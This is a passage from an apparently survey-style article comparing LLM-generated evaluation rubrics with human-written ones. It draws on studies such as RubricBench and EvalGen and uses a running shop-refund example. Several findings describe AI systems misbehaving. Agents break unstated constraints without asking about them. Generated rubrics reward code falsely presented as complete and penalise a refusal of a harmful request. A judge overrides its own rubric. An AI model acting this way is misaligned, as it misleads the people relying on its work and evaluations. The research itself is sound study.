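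Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem. More than 92% of each model's solutions passed the test of what the description still stated. Among those that passed, the share that failed at least one hidden test, averaged across problems, was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1. With so few problems, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

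The individual problems are more informative than the averages:

| What the model read | What the researchers removed | Did passing solutions meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Return the prime factors of a number | List them in ascending order | Always |
| Return the unique elements in a list | Sort them in ascending order | Never |
| Return a sorted copy of a list | Sort in descending order if the first and last numbers have an even sum | Never |
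| Swap the case of each letter | Reverse the text if it contains no letters | Never |

The last two are clear cases of missing information. Even a careful reader would not guess that a list should run backwards when two of its numbers have an even sum. The first two have the same hidden constraint but opposite results. The usual way of finding prime factors happens to produce them in order, so the models did what the developer wanted without having to infer it.

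The 54.5% and 63.5% figures therefore depend on which constraints the researchers chose to delete, and one person decided what each imaginary developer wanted, so they don't estimate how often real developers leave something out. But they show that code can pass a fair test of everything in its instructions and still go against what someone wanted, just as the grinder refund passed all the criteria from the shop's prompt.

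Haing and colleagues also found that the failures were consistent. For 45 of the 47 problems they could score for Claude Sonnet 4.6, either every passing solution violated the intent or none did. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports similar consistency on other programming tasks. All ten programs written from an incomplete description behaved identically on 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark version.

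An evaluator could look for missing information by generating several rubrics from the same prompt and investigating where they disagree. This method is less reliable if the model settles on the same reading each time, because the rubrics would then agree even if that reading were wrong. Five drafts of the shop's rubric could all omit the refund limit, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

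### Tools, documents and logs

Supporters of generated criteria can reply that the criteria don't have to be based on the prompt alone. Two shops with identical prompts probably have different refund tools, help pages and past conversations. Tkachenko and colleagues encourage evaluators to give Rubricon as much reference material as possible. The same-prompt argument still applies to whatever the model reads, but two developers are much less likely to supply the same documents than the same prompt.

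This reply is strong where someone has recorded the owner's wishes. If the description of the shop's refund tool includes a $100 maximum, a model only has to notice it, though models don't always do so. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements that an agent could discover by looking around. For example, a request to delete old documents implicitly excludes files that have no backup, and an agent could check for backups first. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks. That number is low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. They also required at least one model to have passed each task, so these are failures of inference, which better models can fix.

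Other tests suggest that information is harder to use when it is scattered. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping assistants, GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements visible in the shopper's request but only 69.8% of those in the shopper's persona. POLICY-TREE-GEN likewise missed many rules that were probably in the design documents it read.

Logs are harder to interpret. *Trace2Eval* (2026) builds tests for coding agents from records of real use and repeats the process periodically, so the tests can follow changes in what users want. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write rubrics from a person's past writing. A good rubric should favour the person's own text over an imitation. With rubrics from a large model not trained for the task, people's own news headlines passed every criterion 76.5% of the time, while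 the best imitations did so 78.7% of the time. With rubrics from a smaller model trained for the task, the figures were 83.2% for people's own headlines and 81.4% for the imitations. The past writing contained useful evidence about each writer, and training helped the model find a little more of it.

Those writers had produced the text themselves, but an application's logs mostly record what the application did. If the shop's assistant has been issuing large refunds for months, a model could reasonably infer from the logs that the owner approves. Records of how staff handled refunds before the shop had an assistant would be much better evidence, if they exist.

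### Asking the owner

A model that lacks information can also ask for it, but a missing rule often doesn't get in the way of the work, so nothing leads the model to ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks and removed different kinds of information. With full instructions, the agents finished the task within its constraints in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions omitted the goal, they finished only 13.8%. When the instructions omitted the constraints instead, they finished 77.5% but broke a constraint in every one of those runs.

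Huang and colleagues then estimated how much more often the agents that asked for clarification would have succeeded with complete instructions. Success would have risen by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only about three where the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints. The shop's refund limit is a constraint of this kind. An assistant can easily issue a $140 refund without it, and a model can write a rubric that looks complete but omits who is allowed to approve the refund.

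Researchers can make models ask clarifying questions more often. An agent trained to do so in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question first on 85.6% of vague instructions. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis gave models a checklist of what to ask about, derived from solved examples of similar tasks. GPT-4.1-mini solved 77.0% of programming tasks with complete descriptions but only 33.9% with incomplete ones. Automatic prompt-improvement tools raised the lower figure to at most 37.8%. With the checklist and up to ten rounds of questions, success on the incomplete tasks rose by about 33 percentage points. However, language models played the users, and Richter and colleagues acknowledge that real people may give less accurate answers.

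Their method suggests a better use for a model's general knowledge, which is to write questions for the owner. Because refund limits are common, a model can generate the question "Is there an amount above which a person should approve a refund?" instead of guessing this shop's limit, and the owner can answer in a few seconds. The questions need care because, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examines 700 underspecified software tasks, unnecessary ones waste the user's effort without improving the result.

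Owners may be able to answer by choosing between examples instead of using words. Peng and colleagues asked each new user to choose between eight pairs of screens, which took two or three minutes, and used the answers to predict other choices. In a trial with 12 people, participants preferred the resulting interfaces to ones a model generated from their own written preferences.

A model that asks the owner clarifying questions is no longer generating criteria without the owner. The questions are a good way to save the owner time, and for some applications a few answers may be enough. They don't rebut the same-prompt argument, because they give the model information that the prompt lacked. They also depend on the owner already knowing the answer, which isn't always true before the owner has seen some outputs, and on the answer being clear enough for a judge to apply.

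## How do generated criteria compare with human-written ones?

Researchers mainly compare generated criteria with human-written ones by counting how many the two rubrics share, or by giving both rubrics to the same judge and seeing which leads to better verdicts. Human-written rubrics usually lead to better verdicts, but the size of the advantage varies a lot between studies. Application owners almost never wrote these rubrics, so the comparisons are better evidence about inferences that models miss than about information they were never given.

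### RubricBench

RubricBench contains 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a label showing which one people preferred. The requests come from existing collections and cover general chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The criteria include requirements that a request only implies, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people.

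Zhang and colleagues asked LLM judges to pick the better of two answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written from the request, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
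| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

When each judge wrote its own rubric, accuracy rose by 19 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 and by 2 to 7 points for the others. Replacing those rubrics with the human-written one raised every judge's accuracy by another 22 to 28 points.

The judges' own mistakes explain little of this gap. Two people judged a random sample of 100 pairs and were right 92% of the time with human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics generated by Gemini. Judges do make mistakes even with good criteria, which is probably one reason their accuracy levels off at about 85%. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

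The gap was largest for safety. Gemini-3-Flash chose the right answer in 25% to 29% of the safety pairs with rubrics it had generated by three different methods, and in about 90% with human rubrics. The human rubrics specified when an answer should refuse, while the generated ones tended to require whatever the user asked for. When a user requested a gruesome, fetishistic description of a real celebrity, for example, the generated criteria required the answer to include those details, so a refusal would fail.

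The same thing happened with harmless requests that nobody could fully meet. One user wanted Java code that would convert any SQL database query into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this and state which cases the code supported. The generated rubric required full coverage and particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. As a result, the judge accepted code that was falsely presented as complete and rejected an honest, partial solution. Another user asked what a sum of money would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate, and the generated rubric favored an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate.

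#### Extra computing

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the generated rubrics by using more computing power. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per request instead of four, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled. Repeatedly revising a rubric also made almost no difference.

Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% of the time with up to eight. Even with only two, it was far more accurate than with a whole generated rubric.

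#### Overlap with the human criteria

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the rubrics had in common:

recall = (human criteria that a generated criterion matches) / (all human criteria)

unmatched share = (generated criteria that match no human criterion) / (all generated criteria)

The methods matched between 26.3% (TICK) and 53.8% (CheckEval) of the human criteria, so even the best missed nearly half. The share of generated criteria that matched no human criterion ranged from 54.1% for RocketEval to 76.2% for Auto-Rubric, which extracts general criteria from earlier comparisons of good and bad answers.

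### What the RubricBench gap measures

Zhang and colleagues call the share of generated criteria that match no human one the "hallucination rate", but an unmatched criterion can still be reasonable. A longer list can also raise this share. If a person writes five criteria and a model writes 15 that cover each of the five once, recall is 100%, but ten of the 15 (67%) are unmatched. The RubricBench version of OpenRubrics wrote about 15 criteria per request, and 72.6% were unmatched. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as the human one, so a sensible but broader version didn't count.

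Another of their measurements suggests that most unmatched criteria were relevant. They had a model rate how necessary each criterion was from 1 to 5, where 1 meant irrelevant or invented. It rated 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones a 1. The generated rubrics did worse, but not nearly as badly as a "hallucination rate" of more than 70% implies. Low recall is the more serious problem, because a judge can't enforce a requirement that isn't in the rubric.

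The size of the accuracy gap also depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. They kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The request combined several requirements, some of them unstated.
- The worse answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
- Judge models made at least two reasoning errors when they compared the answers.

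This makes RubricBench a good test of difficult cases and explains why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. Most of a shop assistant's replies would be easier to judge, so the average gap between generated and human-written criteria would probably be smaller there. But an evaluator most needs good criteria for replies whose flaws are easy to miss.

#### Missed inference or missing information?

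The annotators, like the models, saw only the request, so their rubrics can't contain an owner's private knowledge. The gap therefore exists because the models didn't infer criteria that a careful outsider could.

If the shop's one-sentence prompt had been in RubricBench, the annotators wouldn't have written a criterion about refunds above $100. A generated rubric that also left it out could still have had 100% recall. RubricBench is therefore strong evidence that a careful person should check generated criteria, but little evidence that the person must be the owner.

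#### Newer models

If the problem is missed inference, better models should reduce it. Chen and colleagues are pessimistic because they attribute the gap to misaligned values rather than a lack of ability, and they say that giving the model more computing at the time of use can't close it. More recent results suggest that a newer model can close part of the gap.

In November 2026, Deng and colleagues had three generations of a Qwen model write rubrics for 230 RubricBench pairs, seeing only the request. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash was the judge in every case.

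| Who wrote the rubric | Recall | Unmatched share | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 34.4% | 64.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.7-flash | 40.0% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3% | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| People | – | – | 75.1% |

The first two models' rubrics were no better than no rubric. Those from the third model, Qwen3.8-flash, were clearly better, and reduced the gap to the human rubrics from about 30 points to 20. Qwen3.8-flash also wrote more criteria that matched nothing on the human lists, but the judge still improved. Finding more of the important requirements seems to have mattered more than avoiding extra ones.

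Elaborate methods also helped less with the newer model. Deng and colleagues' own system, which reuses criteria from past rubrics, raised accuracy from 47.1% to 53.3% with Qwen3.7-flash, but only from 54.9% to 55.9% with Qwen3.8-flash. The "flash" models are the faster and cheaper ones in their family, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, but the remaining gap of 20 points is large.

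### When a generated rubric is worse than none

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than using no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, using two benchmarks and having the judge model write its own rubrics. They used 350 answer pairs from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The other benchmark, PPE, has about 10,200 pairs labelled with people's preferences and is one of the collections that RubricBench draws on.

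| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Rubric from the prompt alone | Rubric from the prompt and sample answers | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 70.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone reduced accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four tests, compared with using no rubric. When the model saw eight sample answers before writing the rubric, accuracy returned nearly to the no-rubric level in three tests and rose well above it in the fourth. Rubrics refined by splitting up broad criteria and removing misleading or redundant ones gave higher accuracy than no rubric in all four tests.

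The often-quoted fall from 55.6% to 42.9% therefore applies to one way of generating rubrics. It is relevant here because an evaluator who has only an application's prompt is likely to generate criteria this way. Collecting a few of the application's real replies first would improve the criteria with little effort, although it wouldn't reveal the shop's refund limit.

Shen and colleagues suggest that generic criteria add noise or distract the judge. Ties between answers may also contribute. Dhole and Agichtein tested physicians' criteria of different breadth on medical conversations. Judges often found that good and bad answers both met the broad criteria, while criteria written for the particular conversation separated them better. Likewise, a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem can both be clear, organised and complete, so a rubric of these qualities draws the judge's attention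 away from the error.

#### Why more criteria may not help

Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a rubric picks the wrong answer, under certain assumptions. The limit falls as the following ratio rises:

(combined edge of the criteria)² / (variance of their combined errors)

A criterion's edge is how strongly it favours the better answer on average. In the simple case of *n* equally weighted criteria, each with edge μ and error variance σ², and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two, the ratio is:

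nμ² / (σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), ten criteria give a ratio ten times as high as one does. If the correlation is 0.5, ten criteria raise the ratio only about 1.8 times, and no number of criteria can more than double it. One model's drafts tend to share errors, so this limit may help explain why sampling 32 rubrics was no better than sampling four in RubricBench.

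The calculation also assumes that every criterion has a positive edge. A criterion that rewards detail will have a negative edge if the worse answers tend to be longer, as many were in RubricBench. Adding criteria like that makes the verdicts worse.

Shen and colleagues' result seems to conflict with RubricBench, where every judge did at least slightly better with its own rubric. The choice of pairs probably explains some of the difference. On PPE, judges were right about 67% of the time without a rubric, so a mediocre one could turn many correct judgments into wrong ones. On RubricBench's filtered pairs, judges without a rubric were right only 39% to 57% of the time and were often misled by length and polish, so even a mediocre rubric could direct their attention back to the request.

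### Agreement between models

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) examined whether it matters which model writes the criteria, using a framework called GER-Eval. Five models received descriptions of four tasks: holding a conversation, following instructions, summarising news and summarising biomedical papers. Each model wrote criteria for each task as a whole, usually five to eight, and then used them to score outputs.

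The overlap with human criteria was much higher than in RubricBench. When the models were given only the task description, 75% to 100% of their distinct criteria for conversation matched a human one, as did 40% to 80% of those for news summaries. This is mostly because human criteria for a whole task are broad qualities, such as coherence and fluency, which any model is likely to generate. RubricBench's criteria are for single requests, so a match has to be much more exact. A rubric for the shop's assistant could match whole-task criteria very well just by including friendliness and relevance.

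Siro and colleagues found that the models applied their own criteria fairly consistently but agreed less with one another. When each model scored outputs with and without worked examples, its two sets of scores agreed between 41% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and task. GPT-4o was the most consistent on three of the four tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude from the disagreement between models that it is a mistake to generate a rubric once and use it with every model. At the least, an evaluator who changes the judge shouldn't assume that new scores are comparable with old ones.

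When the models applied human criteria, their scores matched people's less closely on factual tasks. The correlation was about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversation and instruction following, about 0.5 for news summaries and below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably know more biomedicine. But the results fit the general pattern in the other studies, which is that models are better at assessing how a text reads than whether it contains what an expert would look for.

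### What developers prefer

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying the preferences of the person an output is for. It tests how well thirteen judges, without a rubric, predict about 500 choices from each of three settings. In two, developers chose between completions or edits of code they were working on. In the third, users of a public chat site chose between answers to coding questions.

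The best judges beat chance by only 6 to 18 percentage points, excluding cases where a judge picked a different answer when the two answers swapped places. If those cases count as errors, the best accuracy was about 61% for completions, 47% for edits and 58% for chat.

Other people couldn't fully predict users' choices either. On a sample of 30 examples per setting, the majority view of a group of annotators matched the original user's choice 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chat. The samples are so small that each figure could easily be off by more than ten points, but the results suggest that a skilled outsider who reads the same code can't see everything a developer wants. RubricBench can't measure this gap because outsiders wrote its human rubrics.

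Mittal and colleagues then used a tool called TRACE to look for the reasons behind the disagreements. A model and human annotators proposed criteria that might distinguish the answers, such as clarity or error handling. For each pair of answers, a model recorded which did better on each criterion. The researchers used these records to fit one statistical model that predicted people's choices and another for each judge. Comparing the coefficients showed which criteria judges weighted more or less heavily than people did.

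Eight criteria had significantly different weights. In chat, judges put too much weight on explanations and too little on details specific to the user's problem. For completions and edits, they undervalued clear, explicit code. In one example, the developer chose a version that spelled out how to treat the first day in a list of stock prices. Five of the eight judges with a stable preference chose a shorter version that left this implicit.

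The judges had no rubrics, so the study is only indirect evidence about generated criteria. But it suggests that a model could list all the right criteria and still weight them wrongly.

### Faults in human-written rubrics

Human rubrics are a sensible standard, but they also have faults. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, present a list of nine, called RIFT:

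| Fault | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Graders can interpret the wording differently |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader has nothing to check the output against |
| Non-atomicity | One criterion combines several requirements |
| Missing criteria | The rubric omits something important |
| Misalignment | A criterion doesn't fit the purpose of the task |
| Rigidity | A criterion rejects acceptable alternatives |
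| Redundancy | Several criteria check the same thing |
| Hackability | A poor output can satisfy the criterion |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Less important criteria carry more weight |

The study used 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks to make 720 damaged versions, each with one known fault from the first eight on the list. A simple classifier that used 17 measurements of each rubric named the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and the rubric. The classifier had an advantage because its measurements showed how each damaged rubric differed from the original, which Claude didn't see. A more useful result for evaluators is that Claude recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a model asked to review a rubric may report faults that aren't there.

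Aich and colleagues also tested the experts' weights. Of the 48 rubrics they could score, ten gave more weight to criteria that a panel considered less essential. In the average rubric, an output could fail one criterion that the panel considered essential and still get as much as 95% of the score. The same weakness gave the grinder reply a score of 53.

However, the panel consisted of five expert personas played by an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Where the panel's view conflicts with an expert's weights, the expert may be right. The personas were also based only on the task's instructions. The method is useful for finding vague, duplicated or badly weighted criteria, but much less useful for finding out what an owner wants.

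### Where generated criteria do as well or better

The best results for generated criteria come from writing tasks. In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a draft, received feedback based on a rubric, and revised the text up to four times. A separate model, trained to score writing for the WritingBench benchmark, then graded the result from 0 to 1.

| Source of the rubric | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
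|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.836 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.849 |
| RubricGen-4B | 0.803 | 0.846 | 0.864 |

Zhao and colleagues report scores for six rubric generators with each of these three writers. In 15 of the 18 combinations, the generated rubric led to a better score than the human-written one. Rubrics from RubricGen-4B, a small model they trained for this task, tied with the human-written ones for one writer and beat them for the other two. The results depended on the writer. DeepSeek-R1's rubrics beat the human-written ones for only one of the three writers, and for another model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, the human-written rubrics gave the best result of all.

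This result calls for caution. Most of the differences are small, and the model that gives the final grade uses WritingBench's own generated criteria, so a generated rubric may have an advantage because it resembles the test. Revision also stops once a draft scores 0.9 under the rubric that provides the feedback, so a stricter rubric leads to more revisions, which might improve the text regardless of the criteria. Four experts confirmed that Zhao and colleagues' trained writing models had improved, but didn't compare the human and generated rubrics.

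Zhao and colleagues show that the way a model generates criteria can matter a great deal. They trained one small model on good examples of writing without rubrics, and it scored 0.725. They trained two others on examples with rubrics written by another model. When that model wrote each rubric in one step, the model trained with them scored 0.719, no better than the one trained without rubrics. When it first listed many possible requirements, then merged them and described each level of quality, the score was 0.816.

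#### Medical conversations

Deng and colleagues found a smaller gap on HealthBench than on RubricBench. They used pairs built by Dhole and Agichtein, each with a physician's answer and a deliberately bad one that a model had written by following rubrics from unrelated conversations. The judge had to score the physician's answer strictly higher.

| Source of the rubric | Physician's answer scored higher |
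|---|---|
| Model, from the conversation alone | 40.0% |
| RubricRAG, which adds rubrics from similar conversations | 47.6% |
| RubricDuo, which also reuses individual criteria | 52.0% |
| Physicians | 56.1% |

RubricDuo came within about four points of the physicians' rubrics, but those identified the better answer only 56.1% of the time, even though the other answer was meant to be bad. Ties count as failures on this test, which probably explains some of the low scores. Because the physicians' rubrics scored so low, the four-point gap is weaker evidence that RubricDuo's rubrics are nearly as good than it would be if the physicians' rubrics had scored 90%.

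#### Resemblance to human rubrics

One generated rubric can also be more useful than another despite having less in common with the human-written one. Deng and colleagues measured overlap using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of generated criteria that match a human one. On RubricBench, rubrics generated from the request alone had an F1 of 39.1 and led to 47.1% accuracy. CaRG, which chooses from a pool of qualities learned from earlier requests, had a lower F1 of 35.5 but led to 50.9% accuracy.

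Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they switched from Qwen3.7-flash to Qwen3.8-flash. The F1 of rubrics written from the request alone fell by about three points, but the judge's accuracy rose by nearly eight. They suggest that criteria outside the human rubric can also help distinguish good answers from bad ones, which fits DoGBench's results on software documentation.

Human criteria still matter, since the human rubrics led to the most accurate verdicts on both benchmarks. The F1 score is a poor guide to which generated rubric will work best, partly because it weights every criterion equally. Missing a minor point about style lowers the score as much as missing the one requirement that decides between the answers.

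### Why the studies disagree

How well generated criteria compare with human-written ones depends heavily on the task. An essay can be good in many ways, so a rubric that leads to any worthwhile change will improve it, and the writer may meet a requirement the rubric omits. In RubricBench, one overlooked requirement can reverse the verdict, as it did with the request for database code. The grinder reply is more like the database request, since it was friendly and quick but wrong about a single rule. Good results from essay revision are therefore weak evidence that generated criteria would catch that error.

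The studies also used different kinds of human rubrics. RubricBench's reviewers kept only the criteria that annotators agreed on and removed any that seemed subjective. That makes the rubrics a demanding standard, but it would also remove anything that only one person cared about. The clinical study of 823 cases used individual clinicians' rubrics, which differed from one another, and this made the generated rubric look better by comparison. We can't tell from either kind of human rubric whether the model has understood a particular owner.

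To answer this question, researchers would need to have owners write rubrics for their own applications, then test those rubrics and generated ones against the owners' verdicts on new outputs. None of the studies here does this. Mittal and colleagues have real developers' choices but no rubrics from those developers. Zhang and colleagues' study included human-written rubrics but no application owners.

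An evaluator can run a small version of this test on a single application. The shop's owner could mark 30 replies, including a few large refunds, as acceptable or not, and the evaluator could check whether grading with the generated rubric leads to the same verdicts. If the grinder refund that the owner rejected passes, the evaluator has found a missing criterion without the owner having to write a rubric. Comparing the wording of two rubrics would take longer and, judging by Deng and colleagues' results, would be a less reliable way to tell which one works.

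## Do people know their criteria before they see outputs?

People's criteria can change as they grade outputs, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* For example, an owner who marks 30 replies as acceptable or not may finish with different criteria from the ones they started with. When this happens, a model can't find all of the criteria in the prompt, and the owner can't list them all beforehand because they haven't worked some of them out yet.

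The researchers noticed drift while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for an application's outputs.

### How EvalGen works

EvalGen starts from generated criteria and uses a person's grades to choose between different ways of checking them:

1. GPT-4 reads the application's prompt and proposes yes-or-no criteria. The person can edit or delete these, add others, and choose whether code or an LLM judge should check each one.
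2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Each check is either a short program or a prompt for a judge.
3. Meanwhile, the person grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The sample alternates between outputs that the candidate checks suggest are bad and outputs that they don't.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with the grades. A report card then shows how well the whole set of checks agrees with them.

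People can also grade a few outputs before they see any suggested criteria. The report card is based on two rates, which the tool combines into an alignment score:

coverage = (bad outputs that fail at least one check) / (all bad outputs)

false failure rate = (good outputs that fail at least one check) / (all good outputs)

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

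Suppose the shop's owner grades 20 replies and rejects eight. If six of the eight bad replies and three of the 12 good ones fail a check, coverage is 75%, the false failure rate is 25% and alignment is 0.75. Checks that failed every reply would have 100% coverage but an alignment of zero.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, which doesn't ask the user about criteria. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On medical records, both caught 33% of the bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. This is modest evidence for involving a person, because the researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves.

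### What happened when practitioners used it

Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The application they evaluated read a tweet, picked out up to three well-known people or things, and described each in a sentence. Its prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags. The participants could look at outputs for 100 tweets.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the generated criteria matched what they wanted. Participants typically deleted some and added one or two of their own. But one of the two who graded outputs first said grading had revealed "some rules that aren't included in the prompt".

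Shankar and colleagues saw two kinds of drift, both of them in the same five people:

- **New criteria.** Participants came across a type of bad output they hadn't thought of and wanted a criterion for it.
- **Reinterpreted criteria.** Participants kept a criterion but changed what it meant. For example, two people at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that *most* of the extracted items be proper nouns.

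Two participants worded a criterion about hashtags the same way but meant different things. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the application to leave Nike out, while the other wanted it to extract Nike without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the "#" character. This matched the second person's grades but not the first's, and more grading didn't help because all the candidate checks had the same fault. The first person had worked out what they meant only after grading several outputs, and another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

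The researchers describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade some outputs to find their criteria. Early grades are therefore less reliable than they look. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to be consistent with earlier grades.

Real owners' criteria may drift less than the participants' did. The participants were evaluating someone else's application, and only three of them changed its prompt, so they may have learned some things that an owner would already know. For example, the shop's owner would know about the $100 limit before reading a reply about a coffee grinder.

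The sessions were also too short to show whether criteria eventually stop changing. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they fully do, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs, and the outputs can change whenever someone edits the prompt or replaces the model.

### One round of drift at the shop

Suppose the shop's owner starts with five criteria: a correct answer, friendliness, brevity, staff approval for refunds above $100, and an offer of a replacement before a refund. The owner then reads some replies, and four of them cause trouble.

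| What the assistant did | Owner's grade | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refunded a $120 order in two payments of $60 | Bad | The $100 limit now applies to the whole order |
| Offered to replace a broken birthday present, with delivery two days after the party | Bad | A replacement comes first only if it will arrive in time |
| Blamed the courier for a late parcel without checking the tracking | Bad | New criterion: does not blame anyone without evidence |
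| Took seven sentences to explain how to return a kettle | Good | Replies can be longer if they contain instructions |

Only the courier reply leads to a new criterion. The other three change what an existing criterion means, and a judge using the original wording could easily have given the split refund and the late present a pass.

An owner who co-writes criteria needs to look at outputs as well as provide a list. A single meeting would probably have produced the $100 rule, but not a decision about split payments. One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone read at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria, though finding rare problems can take far more reading than that.

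Giving a model more documents may not be enough, because no document can contain a decision that the owner hasn't made. Questions from a model, such as whether a limit applies to each payment or to the whole order, could still lead some owners to decide before they see a bad reply.

RubricBench's annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, so, given drift, those rubrics were something like first drafts. They still easily beat the generated rubrics, so people clearly know many of their criteria before they see outputs.

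### Do criteria settle?

Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, found that experts changed their criteria early and made few changes after that. The study tested Attune, a system for scoring records such as student essays. A model compares pairs of records, generates reasons for its choices, and turns those reasons into criteria. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation spent 35 to 40 minutes correcting the system's criteria and scores on a task suited to their expertise.

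Five of the eight added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. Some additions came from spot checks of individual records. An emergency surgeon scoring the severity of patients' injuries added age after noticing that blood loss is more serious for children. A teaching assistant added opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading essays where these seemed to matter.

After this first inspection, the experts rarely went back to the list. This is evidence that criteria don't keep drifting indefinitely, although Attune may have reduced the need for changes by deriving its criteria from the records. The interface also made definitions hard to revise, so several people deleted a criterion and added it again with new wording.

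The experts still adjusted how the criteria affected the scores. One asked for less weight on the number of relevant examples and more on persuasive reasoning. People may therefore settle on criteria before they settle on weights, though some of these adjustments may have corrected the system when what the expert wanted hadn't changed.

In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), six participants wrote, used and revised rubrics for an advertisement and for a type of writing they chose, such as science fiction or technical documentation. After the first attempt, they revised and reapplied the rubric an average of 1.9 times before they were satisfied. One participant noticed that the criterion for organisation was also leading to grammar edits and narrowed it to structure. Another said that using a new rubric immediately helped them "spot flaws" in it.

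It isn't clear how many of these revisions came from seeing the rubric in use, because iRULER also criticises rubrics and suggests improvements. In a separate experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics without applying them to any text, and a model scored the final rubrics for qualities like clear wording and distinct performance levels. Rubrics written with iRULER's explanations and suggestions averaged 86.3 out of 100, compared with 78.4 for those written with only general comments. So feedback from a model can improve the form of a rubric before its author has seen any outputs, but a well-formed rubric can still require the wrong things.

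Judging the rubric and the essay together was also tiring. One of the six said it felt like their "brain was splitting in two". A shop owner might find it easier to grade a batch of replies first and then let the evaluator suggest new wording.

### Learning criteria from comments

Owners might not have to write the criteria themselves if a model could infer them from comments on outputs. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with comments attached to particular passages. AutoMetrics also builds its measures from human feedback, but *Feedback-to-Rubrics* aims to produce a rubric that people can read and reuse.

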